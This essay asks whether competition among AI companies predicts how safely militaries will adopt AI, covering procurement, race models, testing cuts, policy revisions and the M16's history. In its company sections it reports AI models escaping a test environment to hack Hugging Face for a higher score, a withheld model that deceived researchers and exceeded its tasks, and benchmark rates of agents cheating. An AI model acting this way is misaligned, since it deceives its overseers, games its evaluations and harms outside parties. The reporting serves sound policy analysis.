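# Does commercial AI competition predict how safely militaries will use AI?

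## What would have to be the same for the prediction to hold

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, investors and researchers, and under that pressure some have shortened their safety testing or weakened their published commitments. Militaries also compete, for higher stakes, so many people expect them to behave the same way. They expect rival militaries to give their forces AI systems before the systems are ready, for fear that the other side will do so first.

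The prediction may turn out to be right, but it is an inference from companies to militaries, which test, buy, answer for harm and keep secrets in their own ways. The best public evidence comes from the United States and its Department of Defense (the Pentagon), also called the Department of War since 2025.

### The inference, step by step

1. Rivalry creates pressure. An organisation believes it will lose something important if a rival gets a capability first.
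2. The people in charge gain by cutting safety. Skipping a test saves time or money, and the saving helps them.
3. Nobody stops them. No regulator, customer, court or colleague has both the power and the will to hold the system back.
4. Failures follow. Some of the skipped tests would have found faults, and the faults turn up in use.

When every rival reasons this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safety because it expects to lose otherwise. Theorists have built formal models of this process. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applies the idea to militaries in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He suspects that a rush to market contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots, and he worries that militaries might do something similar.

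Evidence from companies applies to militaries only as far as each step from competition to unsafe AI works the same way in both. Suppose the record shows that executives under pressure approve early releases. The same pressure might cause only delays and arguments if an outsider can stop a weapons programme, but it could do more damage than it ever did in a company if nobody outside the programme can even see the fault. The differences between militaries and companies could therefore make the prediction too pessimistic or too optimistic.

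### How the Pentagon buys a weapon, and how a company releases a model

A purchase begins when military users describe something they cannot do and officials turn that into specifications. The military then looks for suppliers, chooses among bids, and signs a contract. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) identifies the contract as a critical point for safety because it sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures.

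Next, the developer or the programme office runs developmental testing to check whether the system meets its specifications. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, places this step before initial production. The factory then builds a small first batch for operational testing, in which ordinary military users try the system under realistic conditions to find out whether it works in combat. Officials decide on full-rate production only after operational testing, an order that *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* also gives. Large-scale fielding follows.

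The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the independent test office) oversees operational testing and reports to Congress. By law, it must approve the operational test plans of major programmes. Officials cannot waive this requirement unless the law itself allows it, whereas the Secretary of Defense can rewrite department policy. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told a panel on autonomous systems, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away," and asked for rules that officials could change without new legislation.

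The standard acquisition route is slow. Across 79 major programmes, GAO found an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years across 82 programmes in 2019. GAO blames delays more on optimistic plans than on testing, which exposes the flaws in those plans. Programmes themselves often blame testing. For urgent needs, rapid acquisition pathways legally skip some of the usual steps. One of them, the "middle tier of acquisition", should take a programme no more than five years, and GAO reported in its 2026 weapons assessment that the Pentagon was using it more.

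An AI company works on a different schedule. After it trains a model, its staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, test what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. Managers compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards must come before training or release. Executives then decide whether to release the model to the public, and the company keeps changing it after release. According to Goussac and Boulanin, two defence technology firms, Palantir and Anduril, told a British parliamentary committee that AI product timelines are weeks or months long. The company that built the model usually also writes the policy, arranges the tests and profits if the model passes, whereas on the Pentagon's standard route different organisations have those roles.

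### Four differences that cut both ways

The military's testing regime, which looks like its strongest claim to caution, works less well for machine learning than for the aircraft and missiles it was designed around. Major weapons must be tested by people who did not build them, and Scharre points out that military specifications often produce sturdier equipment than commercial ones do, even at the expense of size, weight or ease of use. Aircraft and missiles respond predictably to the same inputs and conditions. With machine learning, engineers often cannot explain how an input led to an output, so they learn less from a passed test. Commercial tests do not fill the gap. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 8,208 benchmark studies of language models in 2025, against 54 in 2022, and found that only about 2 percent of such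 work concerned defence. A commander could end up with an AI system whose certificate looks like a fighter jet's but is much less reliable. The independent test office has also had fewer staff since Hegseth ordered cuts there in 2025.

The buyer differs as well. An AI company has many customers, most of whom have little say over how it tests. A weapons maker often has one main customer, which can write a safety demand into the contract and refuse delivery until the supplier meets it. But programme officials may not use that power, because they have budgets and schedules to defend, and the troops who use the weapons cannot choose another supplier. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazard called vortex ring state, and in April 2000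 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. Pressure to cut testing can therefore come from funding deadlines as well as from foreign rivals.

Legal liability is weaker on the military side. People injured by a commercial product can often sue its maker, while American law shields the government and many of its contractors from many such suits. Armed forces are also used to accidents. According to figures Scharre cites, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents outside war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents of all kinds made up nearly 32 percent of deaths in the force. An institution that treats such losses as part of the job may also accept unreliable machines. But a military that fields a bad weapon puts its own soldiers at risk and could lose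 a battle, which may make generals more careful than the threat of a lawsuit would.

Military AI is also more secret than commercial AI. Outsiders start testing a commercial model on the day of its release and publish what goes wrong, whereas much military AI is classified. Secrecy could help a careful programme, since a project that outsiders have never heard of can be delayed by a year without embarrassing anyone or moving a share price. It can equally help a careless programme hide its failures. Even specialists have trouble finding out what happens. Goussac and Boulanin studied how states apply their promises of responsible military AI while speeding up procurement, and concluded that this "remains difficult to establish". Secrecy also leaves rivals guessing about each other, and nervous planners tend to overestimate their rivals.

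### Three meanings of "safety"

People who argue about whether militaries will use AI safely often mean different things by "safe". They may mean that the system works reliably, or that it does not harm the wrong people, such as civilians or friendly troops. Or they may mean that it stays under human command, so that people can direct it and stop it.

A system can have any of these qualities without the others. A missile can hit the exact building its operator picked every time, even if that building is a school. A drone swarm can work well and choose lawful targets but move too fast for any officer to call it off.

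Militaries have different incentives for reliability, control and the protection of civilians. Commanders want reliable equipment because they lose fights without it. They also want control of their own forces, and Scharre counts both as pressures against a race to the bottom. Protecting foreign civilians depends much more on law, politics and conscience, because the force that makes the mistake does not suffer the deaths. Militaries could also give up control to gain speed. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked what the United States would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that what works on the battlefield will decide such questions in the end.

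AI companies usually use "safety" to mean that a model will not give harmful advice, act against its developers' intentions or help people build weapons. A company that drops a test for dangerous biological knowledge has cut safety in this sense, but its decision is weak evidence about whether an army would skip reliability trials on a drone.

### Is military rivalry like market rivalry?

A company that falls behind usually finds out soon because customers leave, but a military can be wrong for years in peacetime, when it lacks that kind of feedback. Scharre thinks this is one reason militaries often adapt slowly. Markets also have regulators who can force every trader to pause at once when automated trading makes prices swing sharply, and no one can do that to sovereign states.

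Scharre goes further and denies that there is an AI arms race in the strict sense. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. Bloomberg Government found only about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. In October 2025 Scharre told 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews on global risks, that the share was about 1 percent and that AI was "not even a priority".

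He sees a competition to adopt AI. The United States and China will have roughly the same technology, he argues, so the advantage will go to whichever military learns to use it well. If American forces are five or ten years behind the frontier, a lead of six to twelve months for American laboratories "means nothing". This matters for the first step of the inference because a military that is five years behind loses rather little if it tests for three more months, whereas a company that releases a model three months late may lose a market.

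The part of the argument about spending needs updating. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) requests $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that link commanders across the services, about 4 percent of a total request of $1.45 trillion. That total is 44 percent higher than the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group rose from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

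Pentagon leaders want to spend as if they were in an arms race, but so far Congress has not agreed. Only $1 billion of the group's request was in the base budget, and $46 billion of the AI request depended on a separate $350 billion bill. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that bill "likely off the table" after the November midterm elections. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reported that President Trump renewed the call for it a week later, with Republican support still uncertain. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. Without the $350 billion, the Pentagon's total would grow by about 9 percent before inflation, just short of Wallace's threshold.

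Scharre also does not think the lack of an arms race makes anyone safe. Steps that one state takes for its own security can leave others less secure (the security dilemma), and officials who believe they are in a race can be tempted to cut tests, even if there is no race. Slow development does not ensure safety either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, which the Pentagon's acquisition chief later called "acquisition malpractice".

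### Four questions for every case

Past weapons programmes can test the prediction, provided that each one faces the same questions.

- **What pressure was there?** If a dangerous rival was close and safety held up anyway, the case favours "more cautious". If officials cut corners with no rival in sight, militaries have their own reasons for haste, and the case favours "more reckless". Corners cut because of a rival look "much the same" as in business.
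- **Who could stop fielding?** An outsider with legal power, and a record of using it, favours caution. If the decision lay with people who gained from going ahead, the military resembled a company. If they could also waive the rules meant to restrain them, it was worse placed than a company with outside checks.
- **Who bore the cost of failure?** Costs that landed on the people who decided, or on forces they could not afford to lose, favour caution. Costs that landed on foreign civilians or on junior soldiers with no way to sue favour recklessness. Companies fall somewhere between, because unhappy customers can leave and some can sue.
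- **Who could see the failure?** Independent testers who see a fault before fielding favour caution. Faults that users expose soon after release match the commercial pattern, and faults that stay classified for years favour recklessness. This question also carries a bias, because the failures available for study are the ones that somebody managed to see.

When the answers for a single weapon conflict, as they often will, the power to stop fielding it deserves the most weight, because it can prevent harm even when the pressure is strong and the people in charge would face no consequences for a mistake.

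## How competition has affected safety at AI companies

Formal models of a race to the bottom explain why sensible people might cut safety even though none of them wants to. AI companies' record only partly fits this theory. The companies have shortened tests and withdrawn a promise, but they have also shelved one AI model and delayed training another.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known version of the theory. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome, since only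 the first AI matters in the model.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. The scale runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, but if it takes too many precautions the rival can overtake it by taking fewer. To do that, the rival has to push its own safety below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, so winning is worth almost *s* − Δ to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

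*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader goes right up to that limit. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, with a maximum of 1.

At enmity 1, a lead of 0.3 produces a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the leader tried for 0.5 instead, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The rival would accept the resulting chance of disaster, just over 80 percent, because losing is worth nothing to it. If enmity falls to 0.5 and neither side gets better at building AI, the same lead produces a safety level of 0.6 and a 40 percent chance of disaster. The rival could still win by dropping its safety level to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is already worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to it.

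Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of disaster when teams' capabilities are drawn at random, evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Their formulas give the following risks.

| Teams, enmity and µ | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
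|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More enmity between teams increases the risk, and having more teams usually does too. More surprisingly, giving teams more information can also increase it. With two teams, enmity 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero under complete ignorance and 42 percent under complete knowledge.

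A team that doesn't know the gap between itself and its rival can only consider the average gain from being less safe. If it lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 55 percent, but a win is then worth only 0.9. Its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.495, so it keeps its safety at 1. But if both teams can see that the gap is just 0.1, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead.

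This finding does not hold when enmity and µ are both low, as in the bottom row of the table. There, teams that know everything run less risk than teams that know only their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Fudenberg and Koh give that problem more weight in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where they find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results are compatible because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot make agreements, while a firm that has made one needs to see whether its rival is keeping it.

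### What a military setting would change

The model's most important assumption is in the score, *c* − *s*, which treats safety only as a reduction in performance. This describes some precautions at an AI company fairly well, such as spending a month checking whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen, because few customers would notice the difference. But it describes the reliability of a weapon poorly, because an army has little use for a weapon that fails.

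The model can account for this if each unit of safety lowers the score by *k* units instead of one. The same steps then give a safety level of Δ/(*ke*). If half of the performance lost to safety work comes back as reliability, *k* is 0.5, and a lead of 0.3 at enmity 1 produces a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. If all of it comes back, *k* is zero and nobody has a reason to skip safety work.

The value of *k* depends on the kind of safety. It may be close to 0 for reliability, close to 1 for an extra check that protects civilians, and in between for human control.

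Other models account for the setbacks that carelessness can cause. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates risk thresholds for a similar game. In its simplest version, each team is either always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk of a ruinous setback is below about 52 percent, the only stable outcome is that both teams are unsafe. Above about 92 percent, the only stable outcome is that both are safe. Between those thresholds, either behaviour is stable once both teams adopt it. The thresholds are very high, so a modest risk of an embarrassing battlefield failure would not be enough to make teams in this game choose safety.

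Militaries also differ in who suffers from a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that something like this holds for a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every task, because an AI that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that lost control of it. They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint to racing and would race only if they expected others to. This argument doesn't apply to a targeting system that picks out the wrong house, because that mistake does not endanger the force that fired.

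Enmity might be higher too. Armstrong and colleagues cap it at 1 in their model, which excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Countries at war can have that preference.

Military secrecy may not help either. In the model, not knowing the gap between teams is safe only if the teams recognise their uncertainty. At enmity 1, a team that leads by 0.3 but believes it leads by 0.1 will choose a safety level of 0.1. Defence planners could make this mistake, since they tend to overestimate their rivals.

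The model also lets each team set its own level of safety without outside approval. AI companies mostly do this, but American law gives the Pentagon's independent test office a say over the testing of major weapons. The model's race also ends when one team wins, whereas armies buy many systems over decades, so losing one contest is rarely final. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a full stop to the maximum. When the danger is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Faster progress in safety favours pacing, but even very fast progress does not rule out racing.

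### Shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who said the testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that evaluators had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but now sometimes had less than a week with a new model. The word "reckless" in the title came from someone who was testing for OpenAI at the time.

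OpenAI replied that it was still prioritising safety and pointed to automated tools and to tests on near-final versions of its models. Automation could well explain some of the reduction in testing time, since questions that kept a team busy for weeks in 2023 might run overnight two years later. But researchers inside the company also complained, in the same report, that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Faster testing does not explain that complaint, which is about what the tests covered.

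Fifteen months later, in July 2026, outside testers described similar time pressure across the industry. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, an article on the news site Axios, reports that some testers had only days with a model, down from weeks in the past. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model and quickly hit its usage limits, so they could not finish large tests before the release date. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the evaluation nonprofit METR, attributed these problems to companies giving testers access voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side."

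Competition between AI companies is only partly responsible for the problems with safety testing, which has also become harder and more expensive for other reasons. Models have begun to detect when they are being tested. Good tests of hacking skill require unpublished software flaws, and one evaluator told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, with the Russian and North Korean governments bidding against him. A careful company would respond to harder tests by giving testers more time, but the testers who complained said their time was being cut.

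### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest case of a company changing its rules because of its rivals. In September 2023 it published the first safety framework of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its central promise was that if a model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide, the company would stop developing and deploying it until those safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

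Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," in remarks quoted by Futurism. His reasoning is similar to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's.

The official explanation is longer. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons in its announcement:

- The danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which no longer proved that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high either.
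- Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so federal safety rules were not coming soon.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible."

Only the last of these is close to the race model, and even there the obstacle is partly technical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts rivalry first, citing a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this "has not yet arisen". So the company loosened its promise because it expected pressure from rivals, before any rival had forced it to.

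An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when the company will still delay a model. The appendix was still there in version 3.4, from July. Anthropic will delay if it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have good safety measures and its own are worse. The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, the case that should worry people most. In the race model, too, safety depends on the size of the lead.

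Williams and Freund, who analysed the revision for the research group GovAI, disliked it at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because since its second version the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. The promise had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could trigger a very expensive pause. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models, including some models that only its own staff use. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the reports. They also note that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

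Some earlier changes are harder to interpret, because outsiders have no good way to tell how much time pressure influenced them. In October 2024 Anthropic moved its full assessments from every three months to every six, saying the shorter interval had pushed staff towards frequent tests instead of thorough ones. In May 2025, the month in which it first switched on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic said it did not consider theft by a few employees the main danger from models of that kind. Both reasons are plausible, but both changes also made it easier for the company to move quickly.

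### The slowdowns of 2026

Competition does not always keep AI companies from slowing down for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI did not know about the incident for a week. It then stopped training new models for two weeks while it improved its safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported.

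On August 7, OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. A week later Anthropic, its main rival, announced that it did not need to pause its own most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards. On August 18 OpenAI nevertheless said that it was pausing some model work, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The race model does not easily explain this pause unless enmity between the two companies is low or OpenAI valued safety for its own sake.

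The restraint had limits. Axios also noted that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework at the same time. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, the company released Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. By then OpenAI had added safeguards, which it lists as stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use. Two more models followed within weeks.

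On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October as a big improvement, above all at working without human help. In tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The cancellation is better evidence of restraint than a statement of principle, because OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready. But the delay was short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

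On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

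Anthropic's six-week training delay may have little effect on the race, even though six weeks is a long time in this industry. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller research projects and Anthropic's competitors continue their work during the delay. Companies have accepted delays of weeks, but there is no recorded case of a leading company accepting a delay that might have made it lose its position.

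Both companies also gave more outside evaluators access, on better terms than before. In November 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that testers had to sign non-disclosure agreements and get its approval before publishing their findings. It paid testers but never made payment depend on the result. A year later, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company and publish independently. OpenAI can still remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for six METR staff, whom the company compares to bank examiners with a desk at the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow cuts.

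These evaluators can examine a model and publish their findings, but the company still decides whether to release it. METR mostly reports to the public, whereas a bank examiner reports to a regulator with legal powers over the bank.

### One market, very different models

AI companies' models vary widely in how often they cheat, whereas we would expect them all to do badly if competition had caused a race to the bottom. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), published in December by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat at their work. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, the worst result of all.

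The amount of competitive pressure cannot fully explain how honest an agent is. The companies that make these models sell into the same market and worry about the same rivals, yet the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Google's two results are stronger evidence, because the same company sold both models under the same competition. Skill, money and management's priorities must also matter a good deal, and perhaps the type of model does too.

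These figures measure something narrower than safety, though. They come from one startup's scenarios, cover one kind of misbehaviour, and do not include how long anyone spent testing. They also cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether competition is making the whole field safer or less safe. Cheating annoys paying customers, so a company might well fix it while neglecting a fault that would harm only people who aren't its customers, such as giving help with a weapon.

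### How much of this is due to competition?

AI companies say that competition greatly affects safety. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) described executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. They are well placed to know, but managers who want to drop an expensive promise also have a motive to blame competition rather than the expense.

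There is no comparison group for checking whether competition shortened OpenAI's testing, because every frontier developer has rivals. Comparing GPT-4 in 2023 with the models of 2025 doesn't isolate the effect of stiffer competition, because tools also improved, staff became more experienced and releases became much more frequent. Some of the shorter tests may have covered modest updates, which would need less work than a new model.

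The sample is also small. Nearly all the detail concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more than most AI companies and receive more press coverage. The complaints about testing come largely from anonymous sources, partly because of the contracts testers sign. Most of the evidence of restraint comes from the companies' own announcements, some of them made while investors were valuing the companies' shares.

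The evidence that competition has affected safety is strongest for companies' promises. Anthropic wrote in its policy that its willingness to delay depends on what its competitors do, so this evidence doesn't rely on anonymous sources. There is decent evidence that competition shortened testing, though it cannot show how much of the lost time mattered. The evidence that competition made models more dangerous to use is weak. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to bypass its safeguards much better than an earlier model did, and its successor had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. But models have also become more capable, so a more reliable one can still do more harm when it fails.

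If this record applies to militaries, it therefore supports only the modest claim that rivals make them reluctant to make binding commitments and impatient with tests. It does not establish that rivals make them field whatever systems they have.

### What held the companies back

Pressure from customers probably helped keep cheating rates low in the leading models. A business that hires an AI agent to write software loses money when the agent fakes its results, and it can switch to a competitor within days. Competition helps safety in this case, but only by discouraging faults that buyers notice and that cost them money. Customers can also push against safety measures, as the Pentagon did when it fought Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models.

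The law has contributed less to safety at AI companies than one might expect, though its role is growing. When the Financial Times published its report in April 2025, neither the United States nor Britain had binding rules on testing frontier models. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require safety frameworks from developers, which Anthropic counts as a success of the earlier voluntary policies. In August 2026 the EU also gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that make them, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a Democrat from California, wants a federal law requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. The Hugging Face attack weeks earlier is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's August slowdown than the EU's new powers, which began that month.

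Staff also applied pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Several senior safety people had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed them without the August pause. In the race model's terms, a statement signed by employees of rival companies is a sign of low enmity, and it is hard to imagine American and Chinese weapons engineers signing one together.

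According to Kahn, Pachocki has gone further and called for the voluntary frameworks to become compulsory, with auditors and government agencies enforcing them. Critics outside the companies want much the same. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down."

Publicity seems to have had the quickest effect. OpenAI paused its training after its models attacked Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clem Delangue, soon told Fortune (2026) that close monitoring of agents was "101", or basic practice. OpenAI, which had been closely monitoring only its riskiest work, expanded its monitoring. This kind of pressure requires a victim who is free to complain. Hugging Face had a press office and a public that wanted to hear from it, but a village harmed by a classified targeting system may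 have neither.

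## The M16 rifle and the Sergeant York gun: how failed weapons led to independent testing

By 1967, many American soldiers in Vietnam had written home that their new rifle, the M16, was unreliable. Parents sent enough of these letters to their congressmen to prompt a House inquiry, according to a James Fallows article excerpted on the history site Bunk. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group POGO, cites the failures of the M16 and a later anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, to explain why Congress created the independent test office in 1983.

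### A rifle the Army did not plan to keep

The M16 began as the AR-15, a light rifle that Eugene Stoner started designing for the Armalite company in 1957. It was a promising weapon. A 1959 Army experiment suggested that five to seven men with AR-15s would be as effective as ten with M14s, the heavier rifle the Army had just adopted. In a 1962–63 comparison, the AR-15 malfunctioned about three times per 1,000 rounds.

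The fullest account of what happened next is the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), which draws on more than 3,500 documents. Much of the Army leadership preferred larger bullets, and the Army's inspector general found that some testers had written up the 1962–63 results in the M14's favour. The Army also expected a more advanced weapon within a few years, so it planned to buy no more than 85,000 of the new rifles and tested them lightly.

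As the war grew, commanders wanted more firepower, and by 1965 there was too little time for thorough testing. The M16 eventually went through about 250 tests, but only two took place in a tropical climate, the only climate in which it had seen combat.

### The powder, the chamber and the brush

The AR-15's original cartridges used a DuPont powder. When the Army wanted the cartridges in bulk, DuPont said it could not reach the required bullet speed within the pressure limit. The Army tested alternatives between 17 March and 10 April 1964 and soon approved a "ball" powder from Olin Mathieson.

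Ball powder drove the M16's mechanism harder, so the rifle fired faster than its designers intended. The limit was 850 rounds a minute, but some rifles approached 960 in later tests. The moving parts bounced as they closed, and more cartridges failed to fire. Testers in 1964 missed this because they did not measure the rate of fire. Yet on 24 and 25 March, while their test was still running, a representative of Colt, the manufacturer, told the committee overseeing the rifle that ball powder pushed the rate above the limit.

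Colt later warned that more than half of its rifles would fail the factory test for rate of fire if the company had to use both powders. The Army let Colt test with only the old powder. By September 1966, troops in Vietnam had used about 99 million rounds, and 89 million of them contained the new ball powder. The factory was therefore testing rifles with ammunition that few soldiers had.

The most dangerous jam had a different cause. After a shot, the empty cartridge case sometimes stuck in the chamber, the part of the barrel that holds the cartridge, and was often hard to remove in a fight. This happened because the chamber had no protective lining, so it corroded and became pitted. A Marine Corps inspection found that this pitting had made about 65 percent of its M16s unserviceable. Chrome plating reduced the problem and cost 93 cents a rifle. Colt proposed it in April 1967, and plated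 chambers arrived that September.

Time called the powder the root of the trouble in 1967, and many later accounts agree. The U.S. Army panel agreed about malfunctions in general but not about stuck cartridge cases, which became rarer in tests after the powder changed. It blamed those on pitted chambers, poor cleaning and worn parts. The panel was defending the Army, and it warned that test conditions varied too much for firm comparisons. The distinction still matters because a better test of the powder in 1964 would have caught the high rate of fire, but only trials in a hot, wet climate were likely to catch the corrosion.

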